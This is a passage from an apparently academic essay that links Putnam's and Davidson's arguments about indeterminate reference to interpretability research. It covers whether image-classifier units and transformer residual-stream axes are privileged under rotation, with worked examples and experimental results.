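The mapping has to be one-to-one. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, gives an example in which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth, and "runs" applies to anyone who is the best friend of a runner. This preserves the truth conditions of "Asa runs" only if Beth is nobody else's best friend. If she is also Cal's best friend, and Cal is running while Asa sits, then Beth is the best friend of a runner and "Asa runs" comes out true when it should be false. Williams's general recipe avoids this by requiring a one-to-one mapping, just as the compensation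 rule requires an invertible Q.

Nimtz raises a further difficulty. An interpretation that matches only the actual truth values is not good enough, because people who understand "It's raining" know when it would be true, whatever the weather happens to be. Putnam therefore constructed a case in which a sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. He gave "cat" and "mat" new meanings that depend on the circumstances:

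- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words apply to what they usually do.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks.

"A cat is on a mat" is still true in the first two cases and false in the third, since no cherry sits on a quark. The actual world is a case of the first kind, so "cat" applies to cherries. Nimtz describes the general method of assigning proxies separately in each possible situation.

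### The premise about behaviour

So far the argument shows only that the truth conditions of sentences leave reference open. Quine and Davidson add a premise to conclude that no fact settles reference. On Nimtz's reconstruction, the premise is that speakers' linguistic behaviour alone determines what words mean. Since many interpretations are compatible with that behaviour, all of them are equally correct. Line 3 of the argument about rotated networks lacks a premise of this kind.

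The best defence of the premise starts from how people learn to speak. A child has only other people's behaviour to learn from, in circumstances the child can observe. Speakers could never pass on a difference in meaning that made no difference to behaviour, so it is hard to see how such a difference could belong to a shared language.

Networks are a different case because researchers can look inside them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects interpretability with the older philosophical project of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. Interpretability researchers can read every weight, so they are closer to the interpreter in David Lewis's version of the project, who has all the physical facts about the person. Knowing the weights would not be enough to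 refute Putnam, however, because networks with identical weights might still differ in content, as with the two Othello clubs.

### 20 °C and 68 °F

Davidson thought the indeterminacy was real but harmless. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) compares interpreting a person with measuring a quantity. The temperature of the air can be both 32 °F and 0 °C without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Davidson argues that an interpreter can likewise use their own sentences to capture another person's thoughts in several equally good ways. John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of a thought could both be correct. Davidson replies that this objection is like thinking a yardstick must change when we call it 36 inches long instead of a yard.

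The comparison is useful only if we know which claims about temperature stay true when the scale changes. For example, a cellar, a room and an attic might be at 10, 20 and 30 °C, which is 50, 68 and 86 °F.

| Claim | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is warmer than the cellar | 20 > 10 | 68 > 50 | yes |
| The attic exceeds the room by as much as the room exceeds the cellar | 10 = 10 | 18 = 18 | yes |
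| The attic exceeds the cellar by twice as much as the room does | 20 = 2 × 10 | 36 = 2 × 18 | yes |
| The room is twice as hot as the cellar | 20 = 2 × 10 | 68 ≠ 2 × 50 | no |

To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The 32 cancels when we subtract one temperature from another, and the 1.8 cancels when we divide one difference by another. The 32 doesn't cancel when we divide one temperature by another, so "twice as hot" reflects only the choice of zero on the Celsius scale. Ratios of temperatures do make sense if we measure from absolute zero, which is fixed by physics. The room is then about 3.5 per cent hotter than the cellar. Scales of weight share a zero, so, as Davidson points out, an object that weighs twice as much as another in grams also weighs twice as much in pounds.

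Davidson applied the same reasoning to preferences. In a passage that Pietroski quotes, Davidson says that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and +13 do too. Multiplying the old numbers by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the new ones. This preserves the order of the options and the equality of the two gaps, which in Davidson's view are the only things to preserve.

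### Whether rival schemes agree

Thermometer readings of 20 °C and 68 °F give the same temperature. The two schemes for "Mars" don't seem to have anything comparable in common, since one assigns the word to a planet and the other to a moon. A defender of Davidson can reply that "refers to" is incomplete until we name a scheme, just as "20" is incomplete until we name a scale. "Mars" refers to Mars in the ordinary scheme and to Phobos in the permuted one, and these two claims are compatible. Both schemes give each whole sentence the same truth conditions. In a passage that Williams quotes, Davidson calls reference a theoretical construct whose only function is to help state those conditions.

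This removes the contradiction, but only for the meaning of whole sentences. In Davidson's comparison, truth conditions correspond to the temperature, while reference corresponds to the number on the thermometer. The comparison therefore protects the meaning of the sentence "Mars is a planet" but doesn't provide a fact about what the word "Mars" refers to. Pietroski's defence of Davidson has the same limit. He points out that there can be a fact about the temperature even if two scales are both correct. Similarly, two correct theories of a speaker's language can describe a single real ability, but they still differ about which object the speaker's word names.

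Nimtz finds the consequences of indeterminate reference unacceptable. The sentence "Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever" would be as much about Mount Everest as about Gene Kelly. Since people think what they say, their thoughts would be equally indeterminate, and nobody could think about any particular thing. Davidson denies that indeterminacy makes thoughts vague or unreal, but he defends the reality of a person's state of mind, which is different from a fact about which object a word picks out.

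Another weak point in the comparison is that we can describe temperature without either scale, in terms of the motion of molecules, but nobody has a comparable description of what a sentence means that doesn't use other sentences. Pietroski admits this difference and sees no reason to worry about variations in notation even if meaning is unlikely to be reduced in this way. That seems a fair reply when we already know that two theories differ only in notation, but it can't show that "Mars refers to Mars" and "Mars refers to Phobos" differ only in notation, which is the point in dispute.

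Davidson has a good answer to anyone who infers that interpretations are merely useful fictions. When evidence underdetermines a scientific theory, the rival theories are incompatible and at most one is true. Measurements in pounds and kilograms don't conflict in this way. *Measuring the Mental* also argues against an instrumentalist reading of the comparison between interpretation and measurement, which treats indeterminate meaning as the same thing as theories being underdetermined by data.

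### What could fix the referents

Lewis tried to block Putnam's argument by restricting which things predicates can mean. According to Lewis, our words refer, other things being equal, to natural classes, and the permuted classes are not natural. In the permuted scheme, for example, "orbits" relates Deimos to Phobos and Mars to Phobos, though neither Deimos nor Mars goes round Phobos. As van Fraassen (1997) explains in *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis's reply requires believing both that classes are real and that they really divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Someone who accepts that division has a reason to reject the permuted scheme that doesn't depend on any further facts about speakers.

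Causes are another candidate for what fixes reference. Astronomers call a planet "Mars" partly because light from that planet reached their telescopes, and Phobos played no such role. Putnam answered that if we add the sentence "Mars causes our uses of 'Mars'" to our theory, we can permute what "causes" refers to along with everything else, and the sentence will still be true under the new scheme. Azzouni notes that Putnam always discussed "operational" and "theoretical" constraints on reference before presenting the permutations. Theoretical constraints are usually a set of sentences that an interpretation must make true, and Azzouni agrees that these can do little by themselves to fix reference.

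Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Putnam had misunderstood the causal requirement. The object must actually stand in the right causal relation to the word; it isn't enough for some sentence about causes to come out true. This reply seems right, because reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change which objects stand in that relation to our words. Putnam could still ask why causation is the relation that matters, but that is a question about which theory of reference is correct, and the permutation argument doesn't show that none is.

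Davidson gives causes a role in fixing content. He accepts Putnam's earlier example of a distant twin of Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a different liquid that nobody can tell from water. A person there and a duplicate on Earth could have similar brains but different thoughts, because different liquids played a part in how they learned their words. Nimtz argues that such commitments undermine Quine and Davidson's own thesis that reference is indeterminate. Both accept that the use of words involves causal dependencies. If we also recognise that speakers tie some utterances to particular parts of a situation, Nimtz holds, only rather exceptional proxy functions remain compatible with their behaviour.

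### The same algebra with different things moving

Putnam's permutation can be written as a case of the compensation rule. We can write Mars as the vector (1, 0, 0), Phobos as (0, 1, 0) and Deimos as (0, 0, 1), and "is a planet" as the weights (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each vector by the weights entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 (true) for Mars and 0 (false) for the moons. The permutation moves the referent of "Mars" to (0, 1, 0) and changes the weights for "is a planet" to (0, 1, 0), so "Mars is a planet" still gives 1. The permutation's matrix is a rotation by 120 degrees about the line that makes equal angles with the three axes.

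In symbols, if f is the permutation and p(x) is the truth value of applying a predicate to x, the adjusted predicate undoes f before applying p:

p(f⁻¹(f(x))) = p(x).

The compensation rule, g(Q⁻¹(Qh)) = g(h), has the same form, but it applies to a network state h rather than to a planet or moon x.

| | Permuting referents | Rotating activations |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | the words and the truth values of sentences | the network's outputs and, unless content depends on geometry, what its states represent |
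| What changes | what names refer to and what predicates apply to | the states and their readers |
| New assignment of content | f∘c, for the same words | c′, where c′(Qh) = c(h) |

A cipher is the linguistic counterpart of rotating activations. Suppose astronomers agree to write "Xars" instead of "Mars", and all their readers know about the change. The new word still refers to the planet. Nobody would take the possibility of such a cipher as evidence that "Mars" had no determinate referent.

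Putnam's permutation argument can be applied to a network without changing any activations or weights. A sceptic claims that the state we take to represent Mars represents Phobos instead, and reassigns the other contents to match. The sceptic could do this even if the network's coordinates were fixed, so rotation adds nothing to Putnam's argument. If a causal theory is a good answer to Putnam, it is equally good before and after a rotation, and if there is no good answer, content is indeterminate even without a rotation.

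Quine's argument varies what words refer to, while a change of coordinates in a neural network alters the numbers that describe the network's states. The two are easy to confuse because each involves a hidden change, a matching adjustment and no difference in behaviour, and Quine's talk of coordinate systems adds to the confusion.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis 2024) applies Quine's argument to artificial neural networks. Demichelis observes that nobody can tell what the number 0.42 means at a particular neuron, and compares an image classifier with Quine's linguist. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, the classifier may come to equate "wolf" with snow. This is a real problem, but a photograph of a wolf on grass would help to show whether the classifier had learned to detect wolves or snow. No photograph could distinguish a wolf from its cosmic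 complement, so the example illustrates a shortage of evidence and not Quine's indeterminacy. The 0.42 may mean nothing by itself only because a pattern across many neurons carries the content.

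## Random directions in image classifiers

If a pattern across many neurons can have a content that no single neuron has, researchers need to know which patterns to examine. Early studies of image classifiers mostly examined single neurons, or units. Researchers ran a large set of images through a network, picked the few that activated a unit most, and asked what those images had in common.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared units with random directions in the same layer and found them equally meaningful. Later experiments count against this comparison. A sceptic could infer from it that no unit has a definite meaning, and perhaps that nothing else in the network does either, though the paper didn't go that far.

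### Judging by the top images

A unit's response to an image is one coordinate of the layer's activations. It equals the dot product of the activations with a vector that has a 1 in that unit's place and zeros everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced this vector with a random one and ranked images by the result, which is a weighted sum of all the units' activations. They tried this on a network trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and on AlexNet, an early and influential classifier of photographs.

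Szegedy and colleagues judged the results by eye. One MNIST unit seemed sensitive to a straight diagonal stroke, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for a random direction also seemed to belong together as well as the top images for a unit. They concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information. They doubted that networks represent each factor that varies between images in a separate unit.

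"Intriguing properties of neural networks" draws a parallel with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Directions among these vectors encode relations and analogies, but "the vector representations are stable up to a rotation of the space", so single coordinates are unlikely to have a meaning. "Unlikely" seems right, because if training favours no rotation over any other, an axis can line up with a meaningful direction only by luck. But this argument about word vectors assumes that some directions are meaningful, as does the conclusion about images.

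A few top images are weak evidence about a direction. For example, suppose a layer has two units and the dataset has twenty images.

| Images | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Mixed direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clear dogs | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Five blurred dogs | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Five clear cars | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Five blurred cars | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

The top five images for both unit 1 and the mixed direction are all dogs, but the next five for the mixed direction are cars. Anyone who looked only at the top five would call both dog detectors. Images of the same kind tend to produce similar activations, so the images at the far end of almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

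### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score over a whole dataset. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact region of the image that shows the concept. To score a unit, they took three steps:

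1. They recorded the unit's response at every location in every image and found the level that only the highest 0.5 per cent of responses exceed.
2. They marked the regions of each image where the response was above that level.
3. For each concept, they divided the area that was both marked and labelled by the area that was either marked or labelled, adding up both areas over all the relevant images.

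A perfect match scores 1. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts its units detect. In the example with dogs and cars, suppose we set the level so that each direction marks its top ten images. Unit 1 then marks all ten dogs and scores 1 for dogs. The mixed direction marks five dogs and five cars, so it scores 5/15, or 0.33, for each concept.

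The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and labelled regions are equal in size, an overlap of one-thirteenth of each region is enough. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked. When they asked people to check labels for interpretable units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by other people.

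Bau and colleagues used the score to test two explanations of why units seem meaningful. One is that concepts appear in most directions, so any set of axes would reveal about as many. The other is that training converges on special axes that match concepts unusually well. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. This is strong evidence against the first explanation for that layer.

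The rotated layer is no less useful for classification, because the compensation rule gives a network that takes it as input and produces exactly the original output.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs labelled by object. The number of detectors fell in both networks. They also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated features. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier that was 50.3 per cent accurate and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original features and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

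The same study includes a real case like the one in the table. For the concept "head", the top images for a mixed direction looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

Bau and colleagues point out that Network Dissection can't identify what a unit tracks if Broden doesn't include it. The 80 per cent fall therefore shows that the rotated axes match fewer of Broden's concepts, but they may still respond to specific things that Broden leaves out.

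### Why the axes are special

The activation function is the most obvious reason a layer's own axes may be special. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, one coordinate at a time, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 90 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (1, 3), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (0, 3). Because the order changes the result, ReLU treats the layer's own axes differently from others.

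Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input and then applies ReLU. Its units matched fewer concepts as the rotation increased. The second was a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after that addition, and rotation did not reduce the number of concepts its units matched. The third, a ConvNeXt, also has no activation function at that point, but rotation increased the number of units that matched concepts rather than leaving it unchanged.

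The modified ResNet-50 gives the cleaner comparison, because a ConvNeXt also differs from a ResNet in other ways. Both networks without the activation function had far fewer concept units to begin with. Removing ReLU therefore made single units about as poor as random directions, rather than making random directions as good as an ordinary network's units. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that studying single units is justified only in layers with certain activation functions.

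In a second experiment, they altered a layer of a small trained network just before its ReLU and then retrained the later layers. Reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. This is compatible with the retraining results of Zhou and colleagues, who rotated the features after ReLU, where the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. When a random rotation is applied before ReLU, no change to those weights can undo it for every input.

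In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) moved the special axes instead of removing them. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with an activation function that worked along axes at an angle to the neurons. After training, the compressed states clustered around these tilted axes rather than the neurons' own axes. The untrained networks had no such clusters. This is good evidence that an activation function can cause the alignment. Bird kept other possible causes, such as the optimiser, as neutral as possible, so the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes in an ordinary network.

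Training methods can also weaken the alignment. Zhou and colleagues found markedly fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's responses during training. They suspect batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns.

### Directions better than units

Units can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions available. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped images by the activations they produced in an early layer of a ResNet-50, and took the direction of each group's centre. They scored each unit and each of these directions using an automatic measure of how visually similar the five images that activated it most were. The directions scored higher than the units.

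Like the earlier comparison by eye, this score is weak because it depends on the top images. It may also favour directions found by grouping images with similar activations. Klindt and colleagues partly address this with another test, in which a program had to pick the image that excited a unit or direction more. The directions still did better than units when the images came from the middle of the range of responses. But the score for top images showed a similar gap in untrained networks, so the gap alone is not evidence of something the network learned.

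*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot in which learned directions also did better. In an automated evaluation, 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, were substantially more interpretable than 100 random neurons.

All of this is consistent with the results of Bau and colleagues, who compared units with random directions rather than chosen ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report that the existing axes in language models also do better than random ones and worse than the best rotation. They add that the axes of vision networks come much closer to the best rotation. They also warn against dismissing an axis because its unit responds to several unrelated things, since the unit may still favour one kind of information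 more than a random direction would.

### When each unit encodes one thing

Recent work tries to explain when special axes should appear. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes agree between vision networks of different designs, and between those networks and brains. They report that such axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The matching networks were more accurate, whichever layer the researchers chose. This may be because special axes help with the task, as the researchers argue, or because learning to avoid a reference network disrupts classification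 more than learning to match one.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that under certain conditions two networks must share their axes. The proof for ReLU relies on the kink in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map can't smooth out a kink. So if such maps relate two networks' states both before and after the activation function, each kink in one network must have a counterpart in the other, and the units match one to one apart from their order and scale. The result covers only units whose kinks affect the next layer. For example, if no network of that design could solve the task with fewer than 200 such units in a layer of 256, at least 78 per cent of the layer's units would have to match.

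De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can recur in many networks without corresponding to a concept. Zhou and Klindt (2026) address concepts more directly in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that a few hidden factors generate the data. Under some further assumptions about the data, they prove that each neuron of an optimal classifier encodes exactly one factor if there are as many neurons as factors, activations are never negative, and the network keeps its activations small.

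A simplified case shows why these conditions matter. Two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, are never negative, and each has mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron's response must also have variance 1, so its energy, the average of the squared response, is 1 plus the square of its mean.

| Neuron's response | Mean | Energy | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 | no |
| 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ | 1.41 | 3 | no |
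| 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂ | 0 | 1 | yes |

Adding the factors together takes energy. Subtracting one from the other would save energy, but it would sometimes make the response negative. The neuron that meets the conditions with the least energy responds to a single factor.

Zhou and Klindt also tested a prediction of the theory on four trained vision networks. In every pair of networks, the units that responded most selectively tended to have the closest counterparts in the other network. This fits the theory, although its conditions rarely hold exactly in practice. They think the largest open question is whether real data have a true set of sparse factors at all.

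### If no axis were special

In the ResNet-50 without its last ReLU, units do seem no better than random directions. A sceptic who started from such a network would avoid the factual mistake about ordinary classifiers. But to conclude that nothing in the layer has content, the sceptic would still have to assume that only a layer's axes can carry content.

This premise has some merit. A unit is a real component that computes one number and passes it on. A layer of 256 units has infinitely many directions, and the network makes no separate use of most of them. If every direction could be a vehicle, a researcher could probably find one for almost any property, so calling a property represented would mean little. Allowing only units to be vehicles would prevent this.

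But it would also exclude directions that the network plainly uses. Each unit projects the previous layer's activations onto one direction before applying its activation function. If the unit's output can represent a table lamp, it's hard to see why that direction can't. Harding's second condition, that the network must use the information, is a better restriction because it rules out unused directions without favouring the axes.

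Units and random directions are different vehicles, so their contents don't compete. This answers the sceptic who might argue instead that they give competing accounts of the layer, with nothing to decide between them. If a house has one thermometer upstairs and another downstairs, we can take the average or the difference of their readings without making it unclear what the upstairs thermometer measures. Similarly, unit 1 in the first table can represent dogs even if the mixed direction responds to dogs and cars.

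In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, networks without the constraint on negative activations still recovered the factors almost perfectly, but each neuron mixed several of them. A later layer could compute any one factor as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

The network that Bau and colleagues rotated is an even clearer counterexample. Rotating the layer turns each unit's old axis to a new direction. Like the turned reader in the plural-verb example, this direction responds to every image exactly as the unit did, so it has the same overlap score. If the original layer had 100 unique detectors, the rotated layer would have about 20 along its own axes, but it would still have all 100 along the turned axes. The rest of the network, once adjusted, would use them as before. Someone who examined only the rotated layer's units would find few concepts and be wrong to conclude that the layer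 had lost the others.

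## Rotating a transformer's residual stream

ReLU makes some axes special because it acts on one coordinate at a time. Almost nothing in a transformer acts on the residual stream this way. The layers take weighted sums of the stream's coordinates, compute with the results and add new vectors to the stream, so an analyst can rotate it and adjust the weights to match.

A sceptic could argue from this that no direction in the stream has a fixed meaning, since any direction could replace any other without changing what the network does. This argument is again a reconstruction. The researchers who have described the symmetry in most detail use it to speed up training or to move components between models.

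### What reads and what writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer starts the residual stream for each token with an embedding, a vector from a learned table. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to the stream, and then an MLP block, a small network of neurons, adds the results of further processing. The unembedding matrix contains an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token, is the dot product of its output vector with the final state of the stream.

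Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list which weight matrices write to the stream and which read from it:

| Writes to the stream | Reads from the stream |
|---|---|
| embedding table | attention's query, key and value matrices |
| attention's output matrix | first MLP matrix |
| second MLP matrix | unembedding matrix |

To rotate the stream by Q, we replace each writer W with QW and each reader W with WQ⁻¹. The network then runs as follows:

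1. The embedding table writes Qh where it used to write h.
2. Before each block reads the stream, a step called RMSNorm divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates. The state (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5 and becomes (0.2, 1.4). Turned by 90 degrees, it is (−7, 1), which becomes (−1.4, 0.2). Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating.
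3. The readers undo the rotation. The queries, keys, values and MLP neurons are the same numbers as before, so the nonlinear steps inside the blocks give the same results.
4. Where a block used to add u, it now adds Qu, and Qh + Qu = Q(h + u). The stream is still an exact rotated copy of the original.
5. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix undoes the rotation and gives the same logits.

The fourth step works only if every matrix uses the same Q. Gong and colleagues checked this on a small transformer with random weights. A shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, but giving each matrix its own rotation shifted them noticeably.

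### Gains and signed permutations

In most models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. The state (1, 1) already has a root mean square of 1, so the output is (2, 1). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, 1.41), and the output should be (2, 1) rotated by 45 degrees, which is (0.71, 2.12). No choice of gains can produce this, because zero times any gain is zero. A 90-degree rotation does work if we swap the two gains. The state becomes (−1, 1) and the output becomes (−1, 2), which is (2, 1) rotated by 90 degrees.

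Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves in general that if the gains stay in place and distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only permitted rotations and reflections are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. In five public models, Sweeney found no two coordinates with the same gains in every normalisation step. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates first, so the signs can only be flipped all together. When Sweeney flipped them independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the logits changed by as much as 105.8. The permitted transformations changed the logits of seven models by at most 0.00013.

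Gong and colleagues, by contrast, give the symmetry group as all rotations and reflections. The two papers are consistent, because the version of RMSNorm in *ARO* has no gains. Any model with gains has an equivalent without them. For example, a reader with weights (3, 5) that follows gains of 2 and 1 computes the same thing as a reader with weights (6, 5) and no gains. Folding the gains into the weights in this way makes every rotation a symmetry again. Sweeney's smaller group matters to someone who wants to publish a list of important coordinates, because a general rotation would spread each coordinate over all the others. A sceptic whose argument is about the network's behaviour can fold the gains first and use the larger group.

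### Why trained models have special axes anyway

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic saw similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had an absolute value above 6. These outliers would be unexpected if the residual stream's own axes had no special role, because a large feature should then point in an arbitrary direction and contribute only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

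Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, provides a more general test. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a state should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of the model's states had a far higher kurtosis, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

The researchers then ruled out possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike didn't remove the outliers. Rotating the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors didn't explain why the model used those axes. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared on the axes the layers computed in, not on the stream's own axes. When every read and write had a different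 rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, so transformers can learn without special axes, but something in ordinary training produces them.

The main remaining candidate explanation was Adam, the usual algorithm for updating the weights. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes them in proportion to (3, 1), whichever axes we use. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so its first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), but Adam's first step is still proportional to (1, 1). Rotating that step back to the original axes gives (1.41, 0), which is a different update from the original (1, 1). Adam's updates therefore depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Anthropic's researchers called their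 conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination and another mechanism might be involved.

Later experiments changed the optimiser itself. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before estimating their sizes. This effectively removed the outliers, which is much stronger evidence that Adam causes them than ruling out other causes. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a forum post, tests the same hypothesis and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *S2D* (2026) cites further evidence that models trained with plain gradient descent keep a much lower kurtosis. Results are less clear for Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models refined with Muon had lower kurtosis than those refined with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher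 on two and about the same on two. Refinement may come too late to remove outliers that earlier training has produced.

*Sliding Networks* (2026) proves that in a toy network a single step of Adam is enough to distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions. The coordinates start as independent draws from a normal distribution, so rotation doesn't change their joint distribution. In the simplest version, Adam then adds or subtracts the same fixed amount at each coordinate, and the result is no longer normal. Its tails are slightly lighter than before, so this step alone doesn't explain how outliers grow.

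An axis that stands out because of the optimiser can still be useful to the network. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) links outlier coordinates in the last layer to the network's tendency to predict frequent words. When a frequent word would be wrong, the other coordinates counterbalance the outliers.

Directions can also be special because of the parts of the model that read them. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained a 12-layer transformer 25 times with one of 13 fixed rotations inserted partway through, and the quality was the same each time. Oskin calls the frame in which the model computes its intermediate results a "free gauge". But the output vectors still make some directions matter more than others. Turning the vectors that attention copies by 10 degrees towards these directions did 64 times as much damage as an equal turn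 in a random direction. Guda reports that the output vector of the predicted token lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which states vary most, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Rotating the entire model turns the output vectors with the states, so all these angles stay the same.

The outliers show that a trained model's coordinates aren't interchangeable, but this doesn't refute the sceptic, because a rotated copy with no outliers produces the same outputs. We can therefore grant that the symmetry is exact and ask whether the sceptic's conclusion follows.

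### The plural direction after a rotation

Suppose a transformer represents grammatical number along the direction (1, 0) and tense along (0, 1). A plural noun adds (2, 0) to the residual stream, a singular noun adds (−2, 0), and the past tense adds (0, 1). A later reader with weights (1, 0) favours a plural verb if its output is positive. Now let Q be the rotation that sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and apply it to every writer and reader.

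| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plural direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Reader for the verb | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Plural noun, past tense | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Output of the reader | 2 | 2 |
| The same state with number removed | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Output of the reader | 0 | 0 |
| "The key to the cabinets", past tense | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Output of the reader | 0.5 | 0.5 |

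Harding's three conditions still hold, as they do under any coordinate change. The rotated reader still recovers number exactly, removing number still leaves it with no information to use, and "cabinets" still makes the network favour a plural verb, although the subject, "key", is singular.

The coordinates (1, 0) no longer stand for plural after the rotation, as the sceptic may point out, because they now describe a different direction. Q sends the old direction (0.6, −0.8), which mixed plural with the opposite of past tense, to (1, 0).

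Sweeney ran this kind of test on real models, using signed permutations. In TinyLlama, Sweeney applied the same signed permutation to the model and to vectors that steer its sentiment, flattery or refusals. The vectors' effects changed by at most 0.00003, although almost none of their ten largest coordinates were in the same positions as before. The features of a sparse autoencoder also keep their activations if its weights are transformed to match the model.

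Sweeney also showed what happens when a component is not relabelled correctly along with the model. A small set of extra weights had raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 52.5 to 94.5 per cent on a sentiment test. On the relabelled model, accuracy was 94.4 per cent when the weights were relabelled in the same way, 62.2 per cent when they were copied unchanged, and 52.3 per cent when they had the right order but the wrong signs.

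### Unchanged and carried along

To conclude that the direction has no fixed meaning, the sceptic also has to assume that a fact about content must have the same coordinates in every description of the network.

Some real mistakes make this premise attractive. Sweeney notes that coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that computes the same function, so a researcher's report that coordinate 17 controls refusals might be true of only one copy. For four models, Sweeney listed the ten coordinates that contributed most to a prediction. After relabelling, the old and new lists shared no numbers. A claim that is true of one copy and false of the other can't be about the function they share, and the premise extends this sensible rule to directions.

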